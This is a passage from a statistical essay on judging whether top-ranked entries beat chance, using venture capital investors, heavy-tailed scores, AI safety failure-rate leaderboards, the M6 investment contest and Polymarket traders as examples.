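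Reshuffling has a technical advantage over the rank density. Each reshuffle gives every analyst a new record based on the same number of companies as before, so an investigator can sort the records and read off the k-th best. The density treats N investors as independent draws from one pooled distribution, but venture capital investors are neither identical nor independent.

### Investors with different numbers of deals

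One company with a very high return can give an investor with two deals a very high average, but an investor with fifty deals needs a much higher return from one company, or several such companies. If single-company multiples have a tail index of 2, a random two-deal portfolio is about ten times as likely as a twenty-deal portfolio to reach a very high average. Each investor therefore has its own distribution of random scores, and pooling these distributions discards the differences between them.

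Let F_i(x) be the chance that investor i's random portfolio scores no higher than x. If the portfolios are independent, the chance that nobody scores higher than x is the product F_1(x) · F_2(x) · … · F_N(x). The pooled formula instead raises the average of these chances to the power N, and the product is never larger than that. For two investors with chances of 1 and 0.5, for example, the product is 0.5 and the square of the average is 0.5625. The pooled formula therefore overstates the chance that nobody scores above x, and so understates the expected maximum.

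In a long list, the error is usually small. Suppose that half of 1,000 investors each have a 0.2% chance of reaching some level and the other half have no chance. The true chance that at least one investor reaches it is 63.25%, and the pooled formula gives 63.23%. The error is serious when the chances are concentrated in a few investors. If two of the 1,000 each have a 50% chance and the rest have none, the true chance is 75%, but the formula still gives 63.23%.

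Below first place, the main effect of unequal portfolios is that the k-th best score varies less than the pooled formula implies, because the number of investors who reach a given level varies less than a binomial count with the same average. Sen (1970), in *A Note on Order Statistics for Heterogeneous Distributions*, derived inequalities for the median and tails of order statistics in this situation. Balakrishnan and Balasubramanian explain in *Revisiting Sen's inequalities on order statistics* that he used a 1956 result by Wassily Hoeffding on trials with unequal chances of success.

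There is also an exact density, which Balakrishnan writes as a permanent, a sum of products like a determinant but without the minus signs. The sum has one term for every possible ordering of the investors, so computing it term by term is infeasible for thousands of them. Simulation is easier because each of the 1,000 rounds of random portfolios already contains one portfolio per investor with the right number of deals. Sorting the scores in each round would give the k-th best score without assuming that the investors are identical.

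Sorting would not make the ranking itself fair to large investors. An investor who averages a multiple of 4 over fifty deals may have a much less likely result than one who averages 10 over two deals, but still ranks lower. The mutual fund studies reduce this problem by ranking t-statistics, which account for the precision of each estimate.

### Companies with several investors

Venture capitalists often invest together. Suppose five investors with two deals each join the same round, and the company's next round is 60 times as large. All five then average at least 30 across their two deals and could take the first five places. The density formula is for independent results, but these five all depend on the same company's success.

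*Large deviation upper bounds for sums of positively associated indicators* (Löwe and Vermet, 2014) gives an inequality for positively associated events: the chance that none of them happens is at least the product of the chances that each fails to happen. Variables are positively associated when any two increasing functions of them have a covariance of zero or more. Portfolio averages are positively associated if the companies' multiples are independent, because a higher multiple for any company can only raise its investors' averages. The chance that no portfolio exceeds x is therefore at least F_1(x) · F_2(x) · … · F_N(x), so shared holdings lower the expected maximum.

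If the 1,000 investors in the earlier example formed 200 groups of five, with identical portfolios within each group, the expected best multiple would fall from 13.5 to 7.9. Real portfolios overlap much less than that, but the overlap matters most at the top, where a single company can decide an investor's rank.

The two errors have opposite signs but may not cancel. In a list of thousands of investors, the error from shared holdings is probably larger, which would make the benchmark for first place too high. Drawing with replacement raises it further because a random portfolio can include the same deal twice, which no real investor can do. A random two-deal portfolio from a group of 20 deals has a one in 400 chance of being the group's best deal counted twice. Some of the top investors' shortfall could therefore come from the benchmark being too high.

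Knicker and colleagues' comparison of the whole distributions is safer. The expected number of portfolios with multiples above 5 is the same whether or not investors share companies, because expected counts add up even when the events are related. However, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-values assume independence, and shared holdings probably make them too small.

A better chance model could keep each investor's list of companies fixed and shuffle the multiples among companies from the same year, industry and region. Five investors who backed the same company would then still share its multiple, and no investor could hold the same deal twice. This would be the venture capital equivalent of the joint resampling that Fama and French applied to mutual funds.

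### Outcomes that the multiple misses

One limit Knicker and colleagues discuss is that they know how much money each company raised but not its valuation. The multiple therefore measures growth only if companies sell the same proportion of their shares in each round. Suppose a start-up raises $5 million for 20% of its shares and later $10 million for 10%. Its multiple is 2, although its valuation, including the new money, has risen from $25 million to $100 million.

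A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a company may raise no more money if it has failed or if it earns enough to do without. Under the study's definition, a company acquired for a large sum before its next round would score zero too. The researchers think failure is the more likely explanation, especially at early stages, but they can't check this. The ambiguity mostly affects the lower part of the distribution, where they found the only significant difference. Failures are also less likely to appear in a database of public announcements.

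The multiple differs from an investor's profit in other ways. It doesn't account for the terms of each deal, such as the right to be paid first when someone buys the company. It gives every company the same weight, even if an investor put most of its money into one of them. The researchers also lack complete portfolios for some investors, so some averages leave out companies those investors backed.

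The benchmark also uses actual outcomes. If one investor is good at finding the most successful start-ups, those start-ups enter the pool and random portfolios can draw them too, which raises the expected top score. Knicker and colleagues add that a benchmark made after the fact is of little use for judging future decisions unless the distribution of returns is stable over time. They present their findings as statements about investors in aggregate, not as proof that any particular manager lacks skill.

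### Persistence and access to deals

The chance model also assumes that every investor could have made any deal in the same year, industry and region as its own. But founders also choose their investors, and they often prefer famous ones. If this advantage in access to deals lasts, success should persist, and several studies have found that it does.

In *Has persistence persisted in private equity?* (2023), Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues used cash flow records for 1,408 US venture capital funds raised between 1984 and 2015. They also had data on the same manager's previous fund for 765 of them. They calculated a ratio comparing each fund with an equivalent investment in the S&P 500, where a value above 1 means the fund did better, and sorted the funds raised in each year into performance quartiles.

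| How they ranked the previous fund | Next fund in top quarter, if previous fund was | Next fund in top quarter, any previous fund | Average ratio after a top-quarter fund | Average ratio after a bottom-quarter fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By final results | 45.1% | 26.9% | 2.22 | 0.75 |
| By results when the manager raised the next fund | 33.5% | 26.9% | 1.81 | 1.01 |
| By results at that time, funds raised after 2000 | 30.4% | 25.0% | 1.37 | 1.05 |

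The first row shows strong persistence, but a fund's final results arrive years after its manager asks for money for the next one. Persistence was weaker when measured with the information investors had at the time, and among funds raised after 2000 the top quarter's advantage was only about five percentage points. First-time funds in that later period averaged 1.45, more than funds whose predecessors had looked best.

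Successive funds from the same firm sometimes own shares in the same company, which would create persistence without any skill. Harris and colleagues checked this by comparing each fund with the firm's second-previous fund, where overlap is much less likely, and found that venture capital results still persisted.

This evidence is compatible with Knicker and colleagues' results, partly because their random portfolios remove some of the persistence. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020) looked at each firm's first ten investments. Each additional company among those ten that went public predicted a rate of public listings 1.6 percentage points (about 8%) higher among the firm's later investments. When they compared investments in the same year, state, industry and stage, the relative increase fell by roughly half, to about 4.3%. An advantage of that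 size could be real and still barely change the best score among thousands of investors.

Nanda and colleagues think early success depended largely on being in the right places at the right times, and they found no sign that firms could consistently choose those places. This supports holding year, region and industry fixed in the random portfolios. They attribute the remaining persistence mainly to access, because a lucky start makes a firm look skilled, and founders and other investors then offer it better deals.

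*Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) tested the effect of fame on individual investors using the Midas List, *Forbes* magazine's annual ranking of the top 100 venture capitalists. Jackson and Strebulaev reconstructed the ranking method as well as they could and compared investors who barely made the list with those who barely missed it. Over the next few years, those on the list were 4% to 8% more likely to invest in successful companies. The companies they had backed before the listing did no better than expected, which suggests that fame brought better opportunities rather than better management.

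The improvement came from companies that later went public or reported high valuations, not from companies with high multiples at exit. A famous investor may therefore get into start-ups that are already doing well but pay a correspondingly high price, and scoring investors by multiples could miss this advantage. Jackson and Strebulaev also found that 5% of venture capitalists had made about 90% of the profits. That concentration alone is weak evidence of skill, because heavy-tailed luck can also concentrate profits among a few investors. Their better evidence is that investors with five earlier successes were about seven percentage points more likely to succeed with a new investment.

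Random reassignment can detect differences between investors when the test uses the whole spread of returns. *Measuring Institutional Investors' Skill from Their Investments in Private Equity* compares the returns of institutions that invested in venture capital and buyout funds with simulations that assign the funds to them at random. The real returns varied more than the simulated ones, which suggests that some institutions consistently did better than others. The published version, *Measuring Institutional Investors' Skill at Making Private Equity Investments* (2019), estimates that one standard deviation of skill adds one to two percentage points to annual returns. The sample covers funds raised between 1991 and 2011, and the effect was stronger for venture funds and in the earlier years. Unequal access could produce the same pattern, since the most sought-after funds can choose whose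 money they take.

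## Scoring a rank when the benchmark is heavy-tailed

Knicker and colleagues gave venture capital investors z-scores, which rely on the benchmark's mean and standard deviation. At the top ranks of a heavy-tailed pool, these two numbers can be badly misleading and sometimes don't exist.

Suppose the chance model produces scores with S(x) = x^(−1.5) for x above 1, so the tail index α is 1.5, and a board has 100 entries. The probability that all 100 scores are below x is (1 − x^(−1.5))^100. Setting this to one half gives a median top score of about 28. The mean top score is about 58, because on a few boards the top score is several hundred or more. About 80% of random boards therefore have a top score below the mean.

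If the leader of a real board scores 40, it did somewhat better than the typical leader of a random board, because only a third of random boards have a leader that scores 40 or more (the tail probability is 0.33). Its score is still 18 below that mean, which makes it appear to have done worse than chance.

### Which ranks have a mean and a standard deviation

The k-th best score exceeds a high value x only if at least k draws do. Any particular k draws all exceed x with probability x^(−kα), and there are C(N, k) ways to choose them. The chance that the k-th best score exceeds x therefore falls like x^(−kα), so the tail index of that score is kα. The score has a finite mean only if kα is above 1, and a finite variance only if kα is above 2. *orderStatMoments* (Wu and Tong, 2026) gives the general version of this condition, which covers both tails. The condition doesn't depend on the number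 of entries, so a longer leaderboard can't make an infinite mean or variance finite.

| Tail index of the pool | Highest rank with a finite mean | Highest rank with a finite standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Third | Fifth |
| 0.75 | Second | Third |
| 1 | Second | Third |
| 1.5 | First | Second |
| 3 | First | First |

*Concavity and Convexity of Order Statistics in Sample Size* (2021) gives an example with an index of 0.75. The expected second-best score is 3 with two draws, 5.4 with three and 8.1 with four, although the best score has an infinite mean in each case.

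In the example with an index of 1.5, the top score has a finite mean but an infinite standard deviation, so every leader's theoretical z-score is zero. A simulation usually gives a different z-score because it has a largest value, which makes its standard deviation finite. If the simulated pool stops at the value that one draw in 100,000 exceeds, the standard deviation of the top score is about 97, and a leader with a score of 300 has a z-score of 2.6. If it stops at the value that one draw in ten million exceeds, the standard deviation is about 244 and the same leader has a z-score of 1.0. The leader's tail probability is 1.9% in both cases.

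Software may not warn the user when a rank's mean or variance does not exist. Wu and Tong used the popular Python library SciPy to compute the mean and variance of the lowest of five draws from a Cauchy distribution, whose tail index is 1. Neither exists, but SciPy returned a mean of −56.6 and a variance of about 10^16.

Even when the mean and standard deviation both exist, they describe a skewed distribution poorly. The second-best of the 100 draws has a mean of 19.3 and a standard deviation of 16. Its z-score reaches 3 on about 1.4% of random boards, ten times as often as under a normal distribution. Because scores can't go below 1, a second-placed score can't have a z-score below about −1.1, however poor it is.

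### The tail probability at a rank

The tail probability avoids these problems because it depends only on S(x). The binomial sum gives this probability, but the Beta distribution, mentioned earlier as a shortcut for simulation, is more compact and simple to derive. For a random draw X from the pool, S(X) is the share of the pool that scores higher. If scores don't tie, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because a draw has a 10% chance of being in the top 10%, and likewise for any other percentage. A higher score has a smaller share above it, so the k-th best of N scores corresponds to the k-th smallest of N uniform random numbers.

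By the same counting as in the venture capital formula, the density of that number at u is

N! / ((k−1)! (N−k)!) · u^(k−1) · (1−u)^(N−k)

which is the Beta(k, N−k+1) distribution. A random board does at least as well as the real one at rank k when its share is no larger than the observed one, so

tail probability at rank k = P(Beta(k, N−k+1) ≤ S(observed k-th best score))

In the example, a score of 40 has S = 0.004. Its tail probability is 0.33 in first place, 0.06 in second and 0.0075 in third. Counting tied scores in S makes the test slightly conservative.

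Statisticians had already made the same replacement in tests of whether a sample comes from a stated distribution. One such test, higher criticism, standardises the deviation at each rank and takes the largest. Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013) show in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* that, with 100 observations, the most extreme observation alone produces a standardised deviation of 10 or more in about 1% of samples that do come from the stated distribution. A higher criticism test with a 1% false alarm rate therefore cannot reject the stated distribution because of a smaller deviation, even one of 5.8 standard deviations at the median.

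Moscovich and colleagues instead study Berk and Jones's 1979 statistic, the smallest Beta tail probability across all ranks. It isn't always the most powerful. In their simulations, higher criticism did best when a very small number of observations deviated strongly, and using only the maximum came close.

The smallest of many tail probabilities also needs its own calibration, because at least one rank has a tail probability below 5% on about half of purely random boards. That estimate comes from the large-sample formula, which is rough for a board of 100. An analyst should either choose a rank in advance or compare the smallest tail probability with the smallest one on each of many random boards.

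### Changing the scale

Applying an increasing function such as the logarithm to all the scores doesn't change their ranking or the share of the pool above each entry. Each entry's S and tail probability therefore stay the same.

Taking logarithms of the scores changes the z-score and can change its sign. In the example, the logarithms follow an exponential distribution, for which Wu and Tong list exact formulas. The logarithm of the best of 100 scores has a mean of 3.46 and a standard deviation of 0.85. The logarithm of 40 is 3.69, so the top score, which was well below the mean on the original scale, is 0.27 standard deviations above the mean on the log scale. The tail probability is still 0.33.

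This holds only for a change to the final scores. If an investor's score is an average over several companies, taking the logarithm of each company's multiple before averaging gives a different ranking, and the analyst has to rebuild the benchmark.

### How safety scores become heavy-tailed

Pass rates can't have a heavy upper tail because they can't exceed 100%. But when most submissions pass nearly everything, it is natural to compare how rarely they fail. Describing a score as "one failure in 1,000 requests" puts it on a reciprocal scale, one divided by the failure rate, and this scale has no upper limit.

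Suppose failure rates in the pool are evenly spread near zero, so that the share of submissions with a failure rate below f is c·f for some constant c. A submission's reciprocal score is above y exactly when its failure rate is below 1/y, so the share of scores above y is S(y) = c/y, and the tail index is 1. More generally, if the share below f is proportional to f^a, the reciprocal score has a tail index of a. The more failure rates crowd toward zero, the smaller a is and the heavier the tail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that advances in alignment have made harmful outputs much less likely, which makes low failure rates more common but doesn't show how they are spread.

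If 100 submissions have true failure rates drawn uniformly at random between 0% and 10%, the lowest rate has a median of about 1 failure in 1,450 requests. The mean of its reciprocal, the number of requests per failure, is infinite. For the second-lowest rate, the mean reciprocal is 1,000 requests per failure, with an infinite standard deviation.

Ratios of failure rates are just as volatile. Given the second-lowest failure rate, the lowest is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and that value. The leader's failure rate is therefore at most half the runner-up's on half of all random leaderboards, and at most a tenth of it on one in ten. A developer could truthfully advertise a tenfold reduction in failures compared with its nearest competitor, and the result would still be consistent with chance.

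These are true failure rates, which a test with a limited number of items can't measure so finely. On a 1,000-item test, about 1% of this pool would have no failures, so roughly 63% of boards with 100 entries would have at least one perfect score. A perfect score means an observed failure rate of zero, whose reciprocal is infinite. A model with no failures in 1,000 items could also still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measures smaller rates by drawing responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which fails more often, and then reweighting them to estimate how often the original would give such responses.

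### Fitting a tail when the pool has few extreme values

First place on a board with 100 entries depends mostly on the top 1% of the pool. A pool of 10,000 results has about a hundred in that region, so the analyst can just count, but a pool of 200 has about two. If the leader scores higher than everything in the pool, counting gives S = 0 and a tail probability of zero, which is far too confident.

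The usual remedy is to fit a curve to the highest values. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which scores exceed a high enough threshold u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution. The estimate for x above u is

S(x) ≈ (n_u / n) · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where n is the size of the pool, n_u is the number of values above the threshold, and σ sets the scale. The shape ξ is one divided by the tail index when it is positive. A shape of zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative one gives a tail with an upper limit.

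A low threshold brings in ordinary scores that don't follow the curve, and a high one leaves too little data. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 ways to choose and finds none entirely satisfactory. It suggests having at least about 20 values above the threshold, which is still very few. In large samples, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n_u, which is 0.37 for 20 values and a true shape of 2/3. A 95% interval would then run from about −0.06 (a tail with an upper limit) to 1.4 (a tail with an infinite mean).

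One common check is to refit the curve at a series of higher thresholds. If the curve is right above one threshold, it is right above every higher one with the same ξ, so the estimates of ξ should stay roughly level. Belzile and Davison warn that these estimates share most of their data and that a level plot doesn't show that the curve fits. An analyst should also plot the observed extremes against the values the fitted curve predicts.

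They applied most of the methods to summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016. The methods that fit the curve above gave thresholds from 14 mm (exceeded on 663 days) to 53 mm (exceeded on 34 days), and estimates of ξ from 0.07 to 0.24. Their estimates of the daily rainfall to expect about once a century were closer together, at 108 to 125 mm. Methods that assume a power law gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm. The lowest is clearly wrong, since more than 53 mm fell on 34 days in those 139 summers.

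It is therefore better to report how the tail probability varies with ξ than to defend a single value. Suppose a pool of 1,000 results has the tail from the example, with an index of 1.5, and the analyst fits a power law to the top 50. The standard error of ξ is then about 0.09. For a leader with a score of 100 on a board of 100 entries, the estimated tail probability is 9.5% at the true value of ξ, 2% two standard errors below it and 21% two standard errors above it. So two analysts who drew their pools from the same distribution could disagree about whether the leader's score is unusual.

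A reasonable procedure is to fix several thresholds before looking at the leader, redraw the whole pool with replacement many times, refit the curve each time, and report the range of tail probabilities. The analyst should also fix the scale in advance. The true tail probability is the same on every scale, but the estimate can depend on the scale because a curve fitted to logarithms is a different model from one fitted to the original scores. This matters particularly for safety scores. Belzile and Davison found that the standard fitting method performs worse when ξ is 0.5 or more. They consider such values rare in practice, but the reciprocals of evenly spread failure rates have a ξ of 1.

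*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) takes a similar precaution with a related question, whether the shape of the tail helps distinguish models once their average and the size of their extremes are known. It tests four open-weight language models on prompts that can elicit toxic text, and sets out five preregistered checks that a claim about the tail index should pass. Some comparisons of leaderboard scores need no tail model, and these are preferable where available.

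### Power law or lognormal

Many distributions look like a power law over the range of the data. The main alternative is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the score is normally distributed. Its tail eventually falls faster than any power law, so its mean and variance are always finite.

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the standard method for comparing two candidate distributions. The analyst fits both, adds up the differences in log-likelihood over all the data points, and checks whether the total is larger than random fluctuation would produce. If it isn't, the analyst can't tell from the data which distribution fits better.

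With few extreme values, a test will probably fail to distinguish a lognormal from a power law. In simulations for *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026), the top 100 points of a lognormal sample passed as a power law 90% of the time. With the top 500, the test detected the difference only half the time. For data grouped into ranges, Virkar and Clauset (2012), in *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data*, found that about 200 points or fewer were enough to reject a power law when the data were lognormal, but reliably deciding in favour of a true power law took about 20,000.

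The lognormal includes the power law as a limiting case. As *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026) points out, the lognormal can therefore never fit worse than the power law on the data used for fitting. A fair comparison has to use held-out data.

Results from human competition tend to favour the lognormal. *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) compared how well three kinds of tail fit the victories of fighter pilots, research grants in two fields and Olympic medals in two sports. The lognormal fitted best in all five datasets. But in four of them the "tail" contained more than 80% of the participants, so the result is better evidence about the general shape of the distribution than about its most extreme values.

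The choice of curve can change the verdict on a leader. Suppose a lognormal matches the example's power law at two points, with 5% of scores above 7.4 and 1% above 21.5. On a board of 100 entries, a leader scoring 100 has a tail probability of 9.5% under the power law and 4.7% under the lognormal. For a leader scoring 300, the probabilities are 1.9% and 0.3%. The further a score lies beyond the data, the more its tail probability depends on the assumed curve. The z-score is less reliable still, because the data may not show whether the standard deviation it uses is finite.

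### Heavy tails and the reliability of top ranks

Heavy tails also have an advantage. Hall and Miller (2010), in *Modeling the Variability of Rankings*, studied how far down a ranking the measured order matches the true order. In their model, each entry has a true merit drawn at random, and its measured score is the average of n noisy observations. When merits are heavy-tailed, the extreme ones tend to be far apart, so noise is less likely to swap them.

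If merit has a light-tailed distribution, the number of top ranks that are reliably correct grows only about as fast as n^(1/4), where n is the number of observations per entry, and adding entries hardly changes it. If merit has a power-law tail with index α and there are N entries, the number can grow almost as fast as (n^(α/2) · N)^(1/(2α+1)). Adding entries then helps, because the leaders of a longer list are further apart. In simulations with 50,000 observations per entry, the top five ranks were all correct 89% of the time with an exponential tail, and the top nine were all correct about 94% of the time with a power-law tail of index 4.

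Hall and Miller also ranked universities by the papers they published in the journal *Nature*. Harvard averaged 67.5 a year and Berkeley, in second place, 34.6, so one year of data was enough to be fairly sure that Harvard was first. The rank-matched benchmark instead tests whether a top score could be a lucky draw from the pool. When merit is heavy-tailed, it is easier to tell which entry is best, but a large lead is weaker evidence of anything beyond such a draw.

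Failure rates lack this advantage because they can't go below zero, and the best ones crowd together there. Hall and Miller show that if true values are evenly spread near such a limit and errors are independent, the chance that even first place is correct tends to zero when the number of entries grows faster than √n. Reciprocal scores have a heavy tail but don't avoid this problem, because taking reciprocals stretches the noise along with the merit and leaves the order unchanged.

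The theorem is somewhat too pessimistic for safety tests. It assumes noise of similar size for every submission, but the standard error of a failure rate shrinks as the rate approaches zero. On a 1,000-item test, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points for a submission that fails 5% of the time, but only 0.1 points for one that fails 0.1% of the time. Even so, if the two best submissions have true failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2% and their errors are independent, the safer one has fewer failures on only about 61% of 1,000-item tests. They tie on 21%, and the less safe one has fewer failures on 18%.

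## The M6 investment contest and Polymarket traders

Every team in the M6 contest chose from the same 100 assets over the same year. This makes a fair random counterpart easier to define for them than for venture capitalists, who can't all buy into the same companies. M6 was the sixth in a long-running series of forecasting contests, and its organisers, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), report the results in *The M6 forecasting competition*.

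Teams in the M6 contest chose portfolios from 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) for each of twelve four-week periods from March 2022 to February 2023. They could bet on an asset rising (a long position) or falling (a short position). In a separate forecasting task, they estimated the probability that each asset's return would rank in the top fifth of the 100, the second fifth, and so on. Prizes totaled $300,000.

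The investment score was a team's total return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns. A team that earned 10% with a daily standard deviation of 0.5% would score 20. The organisers' benchmark, an equal investment in all 100 assets, scored 0.45. Of the 163 teams that competed all year, 15 copied the benchmark. The other 148 averaged −3.4, and 32% of them beat the benchmark.

### Choosing the exceptions after the result

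The organisers wanted to contribute to the debate over the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all available information, so nobody can consistently beat the market by picking assets. They concluded that the hypothesis held for the great majority of teams but not for the top ones, a few of which earned about 30%. They warned that one year was too short to settle the question and that luck might have helped the top teams.

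The organisers identified the top teams by their scores, but some teams would rank at the top even if luck alone determined the scores. They noted that a normal distribution would put about 16% of teams above 6.4, one standard deviation above the average, and that 16 teams (11%) scored that high. The expected share is the same whether skill or luck causes the spread, so this count can't distinguish between them.

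A rough chance model is more informative. It assumes that a team has no skill, an expected return of zero and independent daily returns. Over the contest's 238 trading days, the standard deviation of the team's total return is √238, or about 15.4, times that of its daily return. The score divides total return by the daily standard deviation, so the score has a standard deviation of about 15.4, however volatile the portfolio. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (Schneider, Rankin and colleagues, 2024) reports a highest score of 32.9. An unskilled team chosen in advance would have a 1.7% chance of scoring that high. Among 148 such teams with independent results, at least one would do so in about 91% of contests.

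The International Institute of Forecasters (2022) said in *Announcing the M6 Forecasting Competition* that several rounds of evaluation would make it possible to separate skill from luck. One team beat the investment benchmark in 11 of the 12 periods, three others did so in nine, and nobody did so in all 12. If every team had an even chance in each period, about 11 of the 148 would have beaten it in nine or more, which is more than actually did.

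In the forecasting task, by contrast, three teams were more accurate in all 12 periods than a benchmark that gave each asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth of the ranking. If every team had an even chance of beating the benchmark in each period, the expected number of such teams would be about 0.03. A team could beat the benchmark without knowing which assets would do well, because it helps just to know which ones are volatile and therefore likely to land in the top or bottom fifth. Makridakis and colleagues found almost no correlation between a team's forecasting accuracy and its investment score, and little evidence that superior insight had produced the best investment scores.

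### Random portfolios and correlation with rivals

Schneider and colleagues built three kinds of random portfolio from the contest's assets, with 1,000 of each kind. They gave each portfolio ten assets in equal amounts and drew new assets at the start of every period. In the long-short portfolios, each position was equally likely to be long or short.

| | Average final value of $100 | Average largest fall from a peak | Average correlation with one another (ignoring sign) |
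|---|---|---|---|
| Random, long only | $100.67 | 19.3% | 0.87 |
| Random, short only | $96.03 | 17.2% | 0.87 |
| Random, long and short | $99.59 | 10.3% | 0.14 |
| M6 teams | $97.60 | 15% | 0.41 |

The random long-only portfolios had better risk-adjusted returns than most teams, but none matched the contest's winners. The long-short portfolios did worse on average than the long-only ones, but their scores varied more than the real teams' scores, and the best were high enough to win.

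In a contest scored on raw returns, risk would explain such a result. Volatile portfolios have a wider range of outcomes, so they fill both ends of the ranking. If a hundred unskilled contestants have independent returns with a standard deviation of 20%, the best one finishes about 50 percentage points above the average, compared with 25 if the standard deviation is 10%. The M6 score removes this effect because doubling every position doubles both the return and its standard deviation. The long-short portfolios were also less risky in that their largest falls were smaller. They reached extreme ranks because they had little in common.

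If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, part of each score is common to all entrants and doesn't affect the ranking. The rest has a standard deviation of about 15.4 × √(1 − ρ). This is 5.6 for the long-only portfolios, so the best of 148 would finish about 15 points above the average. It is close to 15.4 for the long-short portfolios, because their positive and negative correlations largely cancel out, so the best of 148 would finish about 41 points above the average.

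The M6 winner finished 36 points above the average. At the teams' correlation of 0.41, the expected lead is about 31 points, and the chance of a lead of 36 or more is roughly 15%, compared with 91% for independent teams. The 15% is probably an underestimate because it assumes that all teams are equally correlated, when the least correlated ones are the most likely to finish first. With either probability, the winning score is weak evidence of skill.

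### Taking risks for a better rank

*M6 Investment Challenge* (Staněk, 2024) simulated 10,000 contests using the assets' actual returns. In each period, each of 163 random teams went long on 38 randomly chosen assets and short on 33 others. The 99th percentile of their scores, which falls between second and third place, averaged 29.8 with a standard deviation of 3.3. In the real contest it was 26.2, so the best teams were well within the range expected by chance.

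This benchmark is probably too high. Staněk chose the numbers 38 and 33 to make the simulated scores resemble the real ones in each period. But with those numbers, only 54% of the random teams' positions were long, while real teams averaged about 75%. The random teams were therefore less alike than the real ones, and their scores over the whole year had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 9.4 for the real teams.

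Staněk also tested whether every team could have had the same expected score. The standard test didn't work with so many teams, because it rejected equality every time in simulations where 163 teams had the same expected score. Staněk recalibrated it by reversing all of a team's positions in randomly chosen periods, which brought the false alarm rate close to the intended level. On the real data, the recalibrated test did not reject equality (p = 0.926).

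Schneider and colleagues rejected a related hypothesis, that every team had an alpha of zero relative to the S&P 500, with a p-value below 0.0001. This does not show that any team beat the market, because only five teams had individually significant alphas and four of those were negative. Chance alone would be expected to give eight in 163 tests at the 5% level. The joint test also requires inverting a matrix of covariances between teams, which has no exact inverse when 15 teams have identical returns. Staněk counted the identical teams as one.

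In the journal version, *M6 investment challenge*, Staněk (2025) added that nobody could distinguish the apparent outperformance from noise. This does not rule out considerable skill, because in the simulations a team with almost twice the expected score of the equal-weighted portfolio won only 1.5% of contests and reached the top ten in 14.6%.

The equal-weighted portfolio won 0.1% of simulated contests. Each random team won 0.6%, even though its expected score was less than half the portfolio's. The portfolio was too similar to its rivals to get far ahead of them.

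Staněk then worked out how a team with no ability to predict returns could maximise its chance of first place by changing its share of long positions. The calculation works backwards from the last period to find the best share for each possible gap to the leading rival. The team starts with mostly short positions, because most rivals are long. If it takes the lead, it switches to long positions so that it gains whenever its rivals do. If it is far behind near the end, it goes short again, because copying the leader would preserve the gap.

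This strategy won 1.9% of the simulated contests, three times an equal share, despite an expected score of −6.8. When Staněk ran it against portfolios that real M6 teams had submitted, with the contest's periods resampled, it won 5.9% of the time and reached the top five 16.6% of the time, compared with 3% for an ordinary entrant. It was also much more likely than other entrants to finish at the very bottom.

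The real rankings fit this pattern. Teams with a below-median share of long positions took 24 of the 25 top-five places in the four quarterly rankings and the overall one, and teams near the bottom also tended to hold more short positions. Such teams took the top ranks even in the final quarter, when the equal-weighted portfolio did well. One prizewinner described adjusting risk according to projections of the leaderboard, but the rankings don't prove that teams chose their positions to improve their rank. Staněk himself won the $32,000 first prize for the two tasks combined, according to the University of Nicosia.

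Leaders in forecasting contests can protect their rank in a similar way. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes leading a mathematics department's World Cup tournament with a few matches left. MacKay switched to more cautious probabilities, which turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers'. The runner-up had been submitting probabilities based on bookmakers' odds all along, so the gap between their scores could hardly change.

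A comparable random entrant in M6 should therefore trade the same 100 assets and hold the same share of short positions as a real team in the same periods, and random entrants should resemble one another as much as real teams did. An analyst could achieve most of this by randomly reassigning the 148 real portfolios among the teams in each period, then adding up each team's results for the year and sorting the totals. Shuffling would keep the same bets on the same days but remove any link between a team's success in one period and its success in the next. It would also break up habits that widen the spread of scores without any skill, such as staying short all year. Shuffling only among teams with similar shares of short positions would preserve most of those habits.

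### Skill at timing on Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens by a deadline. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) studied 9.3 million trades by 491,000 accounts on 338 geopolitical questions, many of which had contracts with several deadlines. Profits were very unequal, but Fan and colleagues still found signs of skill by dividing each profit into two parts.

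A week before the US strike on Iran of February 28, 2026, a contract for a strike by that date cost 20 cents and one for a strike by December 31 cost 75 cents. The market therefore gave a strike a 75% chance of happening by the end of the year and, if it did happen, about a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) of happening by February 28. For an account that buys q shares at price p, the profit splits exactly as

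q(y − p) = q·G·(Y − π) + q·Y·(y − G)

π is the price of the contract with the latest deadline, and G is p/π. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens by the contract's own deadline and 0 otherwise, and Y is defined the same way for the latest deadline. The first term is profit from betting on whether the event happens, and the second is profit from betting on when.

Someone who bought 100 shares of the February contract at 20 cents made $80, of which $6.67 came from "whether" and $73.33 from "when". If the strike had come in June, the same buyer would have gained $6.67 on "whether" but lost $26.67 on "when", for a net loss of $20.

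To test an account for skill, Fan and colleagues reversed the direction of all its trades on randomly chosen questions, repeated this 2,000 times, and compared the account's real profit with the simulated profits. They then estimated how many accounts had skill after allowing for luck.

| | Whether | When |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts tested, at least five questions | 71,133 | 13,241 |
| Significant at the 5% level | 5.0% | 7.8% |
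| Estimated to have true skill | 0.0% | 1.4–3.8% |
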